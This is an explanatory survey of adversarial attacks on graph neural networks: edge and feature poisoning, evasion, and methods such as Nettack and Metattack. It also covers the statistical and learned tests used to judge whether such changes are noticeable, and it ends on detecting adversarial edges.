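# Detecting attacks on graph neural networks

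## Graph neural networks and the ways they can be attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). It predicts something about a node from the node's own data and the data of its neighbours, the nodes that share an edge with it. In a bank's graph, the nodes might be accounts and the edges payments. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields of use, including drug discovery, traffic, power grids and fraud detection, and treats GNNs as the default model for relational data.

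Attackers can also exploit a graph neural network's use of links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections with several high-credit customers. A model that scores an account partly by its connections then rates the fraudsters' accounts too highly. Detecting such an attack means working out from the graph, the predictions or the model itself that somebody has interfered.

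### How the model reaches a prediction

Two tables of numbers describe a graph of this kind. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of data per node. An account's row might hold its age and turnover. In Cora, a widely used citation network, each paper's row holds 1,433 numbers that record which words the paper contains. In node classification, every node belongs to one of a few classes, such as paper topics. The analyst knows the classes of a few nodes, and the model predicts the rest.

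In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on the features and links of every paper in the Cora dataset, but on the labels of only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total. Much of the research on attacks uses this setup, called transductive learning. Because the nodes to be classified are already part of the training data, a false edge next to one of them can corrupt the training as well as the prediction.

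A GNN computes by message passing. Each node has a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. In each round, or layer, every node collects its neighbours' current representations, combines them with its own, and applies a learned transformation to the result. After two rounds, a node's representation includes information from nodes two steps away. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result, and all nodes share the same transformation. As Bahi points out, this lets one trained model handle graphs of any size and shape.

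The model that most attack papers start from is the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\big)\, W^{(1)}\Big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding it gives every node an edge to itself, so that a node's own data enter the sum. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of edges, the one to itself included. $\hat{A}$ is therefore the adjacency matrix with every edge scaled down according to how many edges its two ends have, and multiplying by $\hat{A}$ is the message-passing step. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The entry $Z_{vc}$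 is then the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,y_v},$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $y_v$ the true class of $v$. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the right class of every labelled node.

Using the links between nodes can make classification much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared a two-layer GCN with an ordinary two-layer network that ignores edges, and found accuracies of 0.80 and 0.56. A gain of that size depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a paper's neighbours in a citation graph are good evidence of its topic. When linked nodes tend to differ (heterophily), averaging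 over neighbours mixes evidence for different classes.

### A worked example

Take a node $v$ in a graph with two classes, A and B, and let every node have a score between 0 and 1 for class A. The model averages the score of $v$ with those of its neighbours, once, and answers A if the result is above 0.5. Node $v$ scores 0.6 and has two neighbours that score 0.8 and 0.6:

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6}{3} = 0.67.$$

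The answer is A. Now an attacker links $v$ to two further nodes that both score 0.1:

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1}{5} = 0.44.$$

The answer becomes B, although the features of $v$ are exactly what they were, and so are those of all its neighbours.

Small variations on this example help explain how real attacks behave. A single false edge would have left the average at 0.525 and the label at A, so this attack needs two changes. Deleting edges alone cannot succeed, because $v$ on its own scores 0.6. Deleting the edge to the 0.8 neighbour and adding one false edge would succeed, with an average of 0.43. If $v$ had ten neighbours and the same starting average of 0.67, two false edges would lower the average only to 0.58, and the attacker would need five.

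Unlike this toy example, a GCN weights the terms of the average. An edge between $u$ and $w$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_w}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of edges, including its self-edge. The result is a plain average only when all the nodes involved have the same number of edges. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in a linear version of the model, a neighbour's influence falls as its own number of edges rises. It confirms the effect on an ordinary GCN, where false edges between nodes with few edges did more damage than the same number between well-connected nodes.

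Because the network has a second layer, the attacker can also affect $v$ without changing it or its edges, by linking the false nodes to $v$'s neighbours. The first round of message passing lowers the neighbours' scores, and the second carries the effect to $v$. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target. It generally does less harm than a direct attack with the same number of changes.

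### Kinds of violation

Changing edges is only one way in. The table sorts violations by the thing that the attacker touches.

| What the attacker touches | What the attacker does | When | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Adds or removes links (structural attack) | Before training or at prediction | Integrity |
| Features | Changes the data of existing nodes | Before training or at prediction | Integrity |
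| Nodes | Adds new nodes and links them to existing ones (node injection) | Before training or at prediction | Integrity |
| Training data | Flips labels, or plants a trigger pattern that later sets off a chosen answer (backdoor) | Before training | Integrity |
| Parameters | Alters the weights of a finished model | After training | Integrity |
| The model's answers | Queries the model to copy it, or to infer private facts about its training data | After training | Ownership, confidentiality |

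An attack violates integrity when it makes the model give answers it would not otherwise have given. It violates confidentiality when the answers reveal, for example, that a certain person's record was in the training data. It violates ownership when a rival sends the model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Such copying does not change the owner's graph or weights, so inspecting them cannot reveal it.

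The main distinction in timing is between evasion and poisoning attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which a trained model makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model trains on the altered graph.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, so they train a surrogate model and attack that, hoping the damage carries over to the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, and can only look at the graph and query the model. Hussain and colleagues assume even less knowledge, with an attacker who sees only the edges. Separately, an attacker may know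 about the defense. An attack designed with the detector in mind is called adaptive.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most attacks on edges and features fit one formula. Let $G=(A,X)$ be the original graph and $G'=(A',X')$ the altered one. The attacker looks for the $G'$ that solves

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')_u,\, y_u\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G_{\text{train}})\big),$$

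subject to

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| \le \Delta.$$

$V_t$ is the set of nodes that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. It contains one or a few nodes in a targeted attack and all nodes in a global attack. $f_{\theta^*}(G')_u$ is the prediction for node $u$ by a model with weights $\theta^*$, and $y_u$ is the node's class. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is often the training loss with its sign reversed, so a low value means a badly wrong prediction. $G_{\text{train}}$ is the graph used in training, which is the original $G$ in an evasion attack and the altered $G'$ in a poisoning attack. The last line is the attack budget. With binary features, at most $\Delta$ edges and feature entries in total may differ between $G$ and $G'$. In the worked example, $V_t$ contains only $v$, and $\Delta = 2$ is just enough. Node injection needs separate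 limits, typically on the number of new nodes and on the links each may have.

Nobody solves this problem exactly. The largest connected part of Cora has 2,485 nodes, which form about 3.1 million pairs that the attacker could link or unlink. There are nearly five trillion ways to choose even two changes. An edge also either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't directly apply the usual method of adjusting numbers slightly in the direction that helps. Practical attacks get around these two obstacles in different ways.

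A further difficulty with poisoning is that each candidate graph produces different weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) measured the damage to the weights separately from the damage to the graph. They altered a quarter of the edges of Cora-ML, a relative of Cora. Weights trained on the clean graph reached an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the altered one, while weights trained on the altered graph reached only 0.52 on the clean graph. Nearly all of the harm was therefore in the weights, and restoring the edges after training would not have undone it. This result comes from one global poisoning attack, and targeted attacks can still succeed against a model trained on a clean graph.

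### The benchmark graphs

Experiments on attack and detection rely heavily on the same few graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia articles. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, class the citation networks as homophilic and the Wikipedia networks as heterophilic. A common measure of homophily is the homophily ratio, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

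| Graph | Type | Classes | Nodes | Edges | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Homophilic | 7 | 2,708 (2,485) | 5,429 (5,069) | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | Homophilic | 6 | 3,327 (2,110) | 4,732 (3,668) | 3,703 |
| Pubmed | Homophilic | 3 | 19,717 (19,717) | 44,338 (44,325) | 500 |
| Squirrel | Heterophilic | 5 | 5,201 | 217,073 | 3,148 |
| Chameleon | Heterophilic | 5 | 2,277 | 36,101 | 3,132 |

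The figures in brackets are for the largest connected component, the biggest part of the graph in which every node can reach every other. Attack papers often keep only that part, and some tables mix the two counts, so figures for "Cora" sometimes differ. The full sizes of the citation networks come from Kipf and Welling, the bracketed sizes from Hussain and colleagues, and the sizes of the Wikipedia networks from Ngo and colleagues.

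These graphs are small, and the citation networks are sparse. Cora has about two edges per node, compared with about 42 in Squirrel. A common attack rate of 5% allows 253 changes in the main part of Cora.

### The standard attacks

Six attacks recur in tests of detectors, and two of them, Nettack and FGA, target chosen nodes. Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, tests single edge and feature changes on a simplified surrogate model, makes the one that most favours a wrong class for the target, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. It skips changes that would noticeably alter the graph's statistics. FGA, the fast gradient attack from *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), computes how sensitive the target's loss is to each possible edge, adds or removes the edge to which it is most sensitive, and repeats.

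Metattack and projected gradient descent (PGD) are designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure and calculates how changing each edge would affect the final error, following the effect through the entire training run. PGD, described by Xu, Chen and colleagues in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), gives each possible edge change a value between 0 and 1. It improves these values step by step while keeping their sum within the budget, then uses them as probabilities to sample which edges to change.

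The other two follow simple rules and need no gradients. DICE (disconnect internally, connect externally) removes edges inside a group and adds edges from the group to the outside. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) presented it as a way for people without technical training to hide their group from network analysis, and *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it as its baseline. In attacks on node classification, the group is a class. Structack, from Hussain and colleagues, uses only the graph's edges to pick the least central nodes and link those whose positions in the graph are least similar.

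A comparison by Zügner and Günnemann shows how much the choice of edges matters. On Cora-ML, a GCN misclassified 16.6% of the nodes before any attack. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised that to 18.0% and Metattack to 24.5%, even though DICE had access to the true class of every node and Metattack did not. About 80% of Metattack's changes were insertions, and 71% of all its changes were insertions between nodes of different classes. DICE also inserts edges only between classes, but with much less effect. Harmful edges therefore typically connect different classes, but this is not what makes them harmful, and Zügner and Günnemann left open what does. Without that explanation, it is harder to recognise adversarial edges, those that the attacker added.

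Much of the early evidence on the strength of these attacks has since needed correcting. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments under uniform conditions, using properly tuned models and 50 targets per run that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On Cora, a single change by Nettack misled a GCN on 29.6% of the targets in evasion and 33.5% in poisoning, so the attack was nearly as effective when the model had been trained on clean data. With five changes, the misclassification rates reached 70% on Cora and Citeseer.

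They also found that an attack's success depends on the type of graph and the choice of targets. Nettack was the most effective of seven attacks on the homophilic graphs but second to last across the two heterophilic ones. On Squirrel, which is heterophilic, one change by Nettack misled the GCN on only 1.9% of the targets, compared with 62.4% for one change by FGA. A result obtained against Nettack on a citation network may therefore not carry over to other types of graph. As for the targets, most studies since 2018 had followed the selection rule of Zügner and colleagues, who took the ten nodes that the model classified most confidently, the ten that it only just got right, and twenty at random. This rule ignores how many links a node has. When Ngo and colleagues included the best-connected nodes of the homophilic graphs, misclassification rates for these were only 5% to 28%, even without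 a defence, for the reason illustrated by the version of $v$ with ten neighbours. Real networks usually have far more links per node than Cora does, so the benchmark graphs probably make GNNs look more fragile than they would be in use.

### What a defender may want to know

A defender trying to detect an attack may ask whether anyone has altered the graph, which of its edges are false, which predictions the attack has affected, or whether the model itself is intact. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. Suppose an alarm goes off for node $v$ in the worked example, when it has two genuine neighbours and two false ones. The alarm does not show which are which. In an influencer attack, none of the edges of $v$ would be false. A poisoned model has exactly the weights that its owner's training produced, so a check for later tampering finds nothing wrong.

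The third question also depends on which nodes count as victims. In *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022) define the victims of a targeted attack as its targets. A global attack has no particular targets, so they count every node whose neighbourhood the attacker changed. Under this second definition, $v$ is a victim as soon as it has one false edge, although at 0.525 it keeps its correct label. A method can therefore do well at finding victims even when many of the nodes it finds still have their correct labels.

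### Measuring detection

A detector usually gives each edge, node or graph a score for how suspicious it looks. The standard summary of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two attacked nodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean nodes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked node scores higher in five of the six pairs of an attacked and a clean node, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means every attacked item scores higher than every clean one, and random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5.

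To act on the scores, a defender has to set a threshold. A clean item that scores above it is a false positive (type I error), and an attacked item that scores below it is a miss (type II error). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are, which matters a great deal in practice. If 40 of the 2,485 nodes in the main part of Cora are victims, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean nodes would have a high AUROC, but 122 of its 158 alarms would be false. With the same error rates, nearly all the alarms would be false on a payment network with millions of accounts and a few dozen victims.

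## When a change to a graph is noticeable

A change to an image is unnoticeable if a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original. Zügner and colleagues give two reasons why this definition does not carry over to graphs. First, nobody can judge by eye whether two graphs with thousands of nodes are alike. Second, an attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to a graph's structure is a whole edge.

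The simplest substitute is a limit on the number of changes. According to *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), earlier work usually fixed an attack budget and assumed that a small one would make the attack unnoticeable. But a change that is small relative to the whole graph can be large for a single node. Two false edges are 0.04% of the edges in the main part of Cora, yet they double the number of neighbours of $v$ in the worked example. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues make the same objection more generally in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), because most nodes in real graphs have few edges and even a small budget lets an attacker cut many of them off from their original neighbourhoods.

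### Statistical tests on the whole graph

Researchers have therefore added a second requirement that some statistic of the graph stay nearly the same. They take one value per node from both the original and the altered graph, and test whether the two lists could come from the same distribution. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the attack counts as noticeable.

Zügner and colleagues test the nodes' degrees, that is, their numbers of edges. In many real networks these roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The test estimates the exponent $\alpha$ three times: for the original graph $G$, for the altered graph $G'$, and for the two lists of degrees pooled together. The estimate is

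$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\Big[\sum_{i} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\Big]^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges. For each fit, the log-likelihood $l$ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted law gives to the observed degrees. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(G) + l(G') - l(\text{pooled})\,\big].$$

If both graphs follow the same law, one exponent fits the pooled list about as well as two separate exponents fit the two lists, and $\Lambda$ is close to zero. At the usual 5% significance level, a value above 3.84 would count as a real difference.

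Zügner and colleagues set the limit for Nettack at 0.004 instead. They argue that somebody looking for manipulation would worry more about missing it than about raising a false alarm. The limit is so strict that two lists drawn independently from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. Passing this test has given Nettack a lasting reputation for being hard to detect, and *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) still describes its changes as "virtually undetectable".

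The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let $F_G(x)$ be the share of nodes in $G$ whose value is at most $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_G(x) - F_{G'}(x)\big|.$$

Hussain and colleagues apply the test to degrees and to local clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them. If a node has three neighbours and only one of the three pairs has an edge, its coefficient is 1/3. A false edge to a distant node adds a fourth neighbour with no edges to the other three, and the coefficient falls to 1/6.

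A third version of the KS test compares node homophily, which *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) introduced as a check on injected nodes. The homophily of node $u$ is the cosine similarity between its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, X_j\Big).$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, and $d$ is a node's degree. A value near 1 means the node resembles its neighbours.

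All these tests need the original graph for comparison. A defender who had an exact copy could list the edges that differ instead of running a test, so in practice the tests mainly limit what attackers may do in experiments. A defender might still use them to compare today's graph with last month's, when many legitimate changes have happened in between.

### How many changes a test allows

Hussain and colleagues ran several attacks at increasing rates and recorded the highest rate at which neither the degree test nor the clustering test was significant at the 5% level. The attacks were not designed to evade either test. The last column gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on Cora after an attack at a rate of 5%, compared with 83.4% without an attack.

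| Attack | Highest rate passing both tests, Cora | Highest rate passing both tests, Pubmed | Accuracy on Cora at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.5% | 0.4% | 75.2% |
| DICE | 5% | 1% | 80.1% |
| Random insertion | 2.5% | 0.5% | 80.6% |
| Metattack | 1% | Did not finish | 76.8% |
| Structack, choosing nodes by degree | 0.75% | 0.3% | 78.5–79.0% |

On Cora, PGD did the most damage and was the hardest to notice. Random insertion did the least damage and failed the tests at a third of PGD's rate. A nearly harmless change to a graph can therefore be easier to notice than a damaging one.

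The limits for Structack follow almost exactly from the arithmetic of the KS test. With $n$ nodes in each graph, $D$ is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. For the 2,485 nodes in the main part of Cora, this threshold is 0.039, so about 96 nodes have to cross the same degree value. Structack gives one new edge to each of the least connected nodes, which moves them from one edge to two. Adding 48 edges, or 0.95% of the total, moves 96 nodes, and the test did become significant between 0.75% and 1%. An attacker who spreads the new edges over nodes of many different degrees can add far more before 96 nodes cross any single value.

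The same formula explains why the limits are lower on Pubmed. The number of nodes that have to cross the same value before a change is noticeable grows only with the square root of the graph's size, so it is a smaller share of a larger graph. An attack rate that goes unnoticed on a small benchmark graph may therefore be noticed on a large one. The absolute number of nodes is still higher on a larger graph. On Pubmed it is 270, far more than an attack on a single target with five edges could move.

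The KS and likelihood-ratio tests also assume two independent samples, but an attacked graph is a copy of the original with a few differences. Two independent samples from the same distribution would normally differ by much more, and the usual thresholds allow for that. Nettack's very strict limit partly makes up for this.

Some large changes leave a test's score at exactly zero. Gosch and colleagues describe a procedure that replaces two edges, $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$, with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$, so every node keeps its degree. If the first edge always joins two nodes of class A and the second always joins two nodes of class B, repeating the swap turns a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one, and no test based on node degrees can detect the change. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* had proposed measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of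 similar degree. Swaps between edges whose ends have matching degrees leave assortativity unchanged too.

The homophily test is harder for such a rule to satisfy because it depends on features as well as edges. The test works best when injected nodes have invented features that do not resemble those of their neighbours. When *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an injection attack that could only attach real users from other graphs, node homophily hardly changed, and no attacked graph scored lower than the training graphs. Changes to existing edges also have little effect on homophily. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), which analyses attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text, derives an upper bound on the change in a graph's overall homophily. For attacks on edges alone, the bound is proportional to the share of edges changed. An attack on 1% of the edges can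 therefore ruin the predictions for its targets while barely changing the graph's overall homophily.

### Bypassing and overlooking

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined what happens when the attacker knows which test the defender will use. They studied four tests: the likelihood-ratio test on degrees and the KS tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and node homophily. On Cora, they used PGD to generate four times as many adversarial edges as the budget allowed. They then added edges from these candidates one at a time, always choosing the edge that kept the test's score lowest. They repeated this for each test at attack rates from 4% to 20%.

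The scores fell by 64% to 100% compared with ordinary PGD, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack's damage to the model's accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points, and it grew slightly against the clustering test and the likelihood-ratio test. Jo and colleagues call a test *bypassable* if an attacker can greatly reduce its score while keeping most of the attack's effect.

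In a second experiment, they drew the edges from a fixed pool equal to 20% of the original edges, and the score rose as the attack grew. It stayed near zero up to attack rates of 5% to 12%, depending on the test, and none of the four tests' scores became significant at the 5% level until the rate passed 10%. They describe a test as *overlooking* attacks if it gives a near-zero score to an attack of considerable size.

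This second result depends less on the attacker's cunning than the first does. In Hussain and colleagues' experiments, PGD passed two of these tests at 7.5% with no attempt to evade them. The result also depends on the threshold. The 5% level is far more lenient than the limit Zügner and colleagues imposed on Nettack. A defender who adopted their limit would react sooner but would also have to investigate a great many harmless changes.

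A test can be bypassable without overlooking an attack, or the reverse. Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100, and an attack that changes 2% of the edges scores 90. The attacker can lower the score to 30 and do the same damage by choosing the edges carefully. The test is bypassable, but it doesn't overlook the attack, because 30 is still far from zero. Now suppose another test counts the changed edges and gives a score of zero if fewer than 5% have changed. It overlooks every attack that changes 4% of the edges, but it isn't bypassable, because an attacker can lower the score only by changing fewer edges, which does less damage.

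More recent work also got past a test with little loss of attack strength, in a setting closer to practice. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, Heijmans (2026) attacked a model that detects patterns of money laundering in synthetic payment graphs. The attacker could redirect 10% of the payments to other accounts. This lowered the model's average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection suited to rare cases, from 99% to 80%. Because short cycles of payments are a typical sign of laundering, a monitoring system might count them. Heijmans therefore added a penalty to the attack for changing the number of cycles of two or three payments. A light penalty reduced the change in cycle counts to its minimum and left the damage essentially the same. Only a much heavier penalty weakened the attack.

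### A learned measure of noticeability

Jo and colleagues attribute the failings of the older tests to fixed rules and graph-wide statistics. Their measure, HideNSeek, replaces both with LEO, a model that learns from the attacked graph itself to score how likely each edge is to be original. HideNSeek is the AUROC of these scores, calculated over the adversarial and original edges.

The AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked, so a small attack can get a high score. For example, a graph might have 100 original edges and 2 adversarial ones, with the adversarial edges ranked first and eleventh by suspicion. The first ranks above all 100 original edges and the second above 91, so the AUROC is 191/200, or about 0.96. Yet the two adversarial edges change the degrees of at most four nodes. In most of the experiments by Jo and colleagues, HideNSeek was the only measure to give a considerable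 score at an attack rate of 2%.

A defender cannot necessarily act on a high score. Calculating the AUROC requires knowing which edges are adversarial, so HideNSeek can be used to compare attacks in experiments but not as an alarm. LEO can run without that knowledge, but adversarial edges are rare, so most of its alarms may be false even when the AUROC is high.

Attackers can still bypass HideNSeek to some extent. Jo and colleagues measured this by generating one set of adversarial edges per graph and adding them in two orders, one random and one chosen to keep the score as low as possible. The bypassable rate is the average reduction in the score at equal damage. HideNSeek had a lower rate than all four older tests, but the margin varied widely between graphs. On LastFMAsia, a social network, its rate was 85% lower than that of the next best test. On the least favourable graph, the reported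 margin corresponds to a rate only about 28% lower.

Even these figures probably make HideNSeek look better than it is. The older scores can fall to zero, but LEO does no better than chance at an AUROC of 0.5, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would hide the attack completely and still count as a reduction of only 44%. The attacker in this comparison could also choose only the order of a fixed set of edges. An attacker who searched for new edges to evade LEO would have more freedom.

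### When the change alters the right answer

All of these measures concern how different the altered graph looks. Gosch and colleagues instead judge a change by whether it alters the node's correct label. Researchers who attack image classifiers assume that the correct label stays the same, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. This is less certain with graphs, because a node's links are part of the evidence for its class.

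Their definition compares the model with a reference classifier, which stands in for the correct answer. Suppose there are only two classes, and the model and the reference classifier agree about a node in the original graph. After the change, there are four possibilities.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | The model has withstood the change | The altered graph is adversarial |
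| **Correct label changes** | The model is over-robust | The model has correctly followed the evidence |

A conventional experiment treats both cells on the left as successes for the model and both on the right as successes for the attacker.

Telling the rows apart requires knowing the correct label after the change, which real datasets do not contain. Cora gives each paper's topic only for the citations it actually has, and nobody has judged what the topic would be if the paper had five others. Gosch and colleagues therefore used synthetic graphs generated by known rules. In their main model, the contextual stochastic block model, each node belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Its features follow a normal distribution centred on its class mean. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if their classes match and $q$ if they do not. For any node in any altered graph, these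 rules give the exact probability of each class. The reference classifier picks the more probable one, and no other classifier can be right more often on average.

They chose $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$ for graphs of 1,000 nodes to match the average numbers of same-class and different-class edges in Cora. They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the correct label changed. The results below are for class centres one standard deviation apart, where features alone gave the right class for 68% of the nodes and features with edges gave it for 92%.

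| Links added to the node | Nodes whose correct label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| Two more than its degree | 99.4% |

Budgets of this size are common in targeted attacks. On sparse graphs, some of the attacks reported as successful may therefore have changed a node's true class, which the model then predicted correctly. The effect depends on how much the edges matter. When the features almost determined the class on their own, even the largest budget changed only 9.1% of the labels. Gosch and colleagues also found many truly adversarial graphs within the same budgets, so GNNs are still vulnerable.

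A low score on the older tests doesn't guarantee that a node's correct label is unchanged. Adding a few edges between the node and members of the other class whose features resemble its own can change that label with little effect on node homophily.

The definition's main weakness is that it needs a reference classifier. Jo and colleagues object that extending it to real graphs is hard, since no optimal classifier is known for them. *AHSG* (2024) used the method to count the nodes whose meaning stays the same after an attack, again on synthetic graphs. On real data, Gosch and colleagues had only indirect evidence. In Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for a paper with a single link typically stayed the same until they had made more than ten changes to the paper's links. They suspect that the correct label would often have changed long before that.

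### An account with many links to fraudsters

A hard case for this definition is an account in a payment network that acquires one real link after another to known fraudsters, until "fraudster" is the most probable answer. In the synthetic model, each such link multiplies the odds that the account is honest by

$$\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)},$$

which is 0.24 for the values of $p$ and $q$ above. Suppose that everything else known about the account makes the odds 50 to 1 that it is honest. One link to a fraudster lowers them to about 12 to 1, a second to 2.8 to 1, and a third to 0.67 to 1. From the third link on, "fraudster" is the better answer.

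Under Gosch and colleagues' definition, the third link is new evidence. A model that changes its classification at that point is right, and one that still classifies the account as honest is over-robust. If the model had changed its classification after the first link, when the odds were still 12 to 1, the altered graph would have been adversarial. The two cases can be separated this exactly only in a graph with known rules. Treating the third link as new evidence makes sense if the account's owner has started doing business with fraudsters, or if a criminal has taken over the account. Gosch and colleagues mention the second possibility, using the example of a social media user.

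The verdict that the altered graph is not adversarial is harder to accept if the fraudsters sent small payments to an honest shopkeeper to discredit the shopkeeper. The payments are real, and the graph and the odds are the same as before, but the shopkeeper is still honest. The reference classifier now gets the answer wrong because it assumes that links arise according to $p$ and $q$, and these did not. Gosch and colleagues treat the most probable class given the graph as the correct label, but that class can differ from the truth about the person. For the bank, this is an attack on the integrity of its model, even though the graph does not meet their definition of adversarial.

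A detector that removed links to fraudsters would clear the shopkeeper, but it would also clear an account owner who works with them. To tell the two apart, the bank would have to find out who initiated the payments and why. An undirected graph, like those in most of these experiments, does not contain that information.

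## Finding adversarial edges

A defender rarely has a clean copy of the graph, so edge detection uses only the attacked graph and scores each edge by how likely it is that the attacker added it. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines the task this way and also assumes that the defender doesn't know the attacker's method or targets. The defender can use these scores to flag every edge above a threshold or to check edges one by one, starting with the most suspicious.

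Edges that the attacker deleted are no longer there to score. This limitation is less serious because attacks mostly insert edges. Zügner and Günnemann found this for Metattack, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found it for every model and defence that it attacked. Xu and colleagues also point to a practical reason, which is that an author can cite anyone but cannot remove citations from other people's published papers.

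### Why false edges join dissimilar nodes

Most detectors rely on the premise that attackers link nodes that are unlike each other. It follows from the arithmetic of message passing. If a node's average over itself and its neighbours has $n$ terms and equals $m$, a new neighbour with value $x$ changes the average to

$$m + \frac{x-m}{n+1}.$$

The shift in the average is proportional to the difference between the new neighbour's score and the current average. In the worked example, $v$ started with three terms and an average of 0.67. A false neighbour that scores 0.1 lowers the average by 0.14, but one that scores 0.6 lowers it by only 0.02. An attacker with a small budget will choose the first. In a homophilous graph, where genuine neighbours resemble each other, the resulting edge is unusual because it joins dissimilar nodes. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*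 (2021) also concludes from theory that effective attacks on homophilous graphs mostly add links between different classes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed the pattern in practice in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. In one case, Nettack targeted a Cora-ML paper that had three links. It removed the link to a paper that shared some of the target's words and added links to two papers that shared none. Wu and colleagues explain that attackers prefer changing edges to changing features because a new edge changes every feature dimension of the average at once, while an altered feature changes only one.

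They also checked whether edges between dissimilar nodes caused the model's errors. After a Nettack attack, a GCN misclassified a chosen node with a confidence of 0.998. They then trained the edge weights along with the model's parameters. Training gave low weights to most edges between dissimilar nodes, and the model classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. The attack had added every edge around this node that connected two nodes with no features in common.

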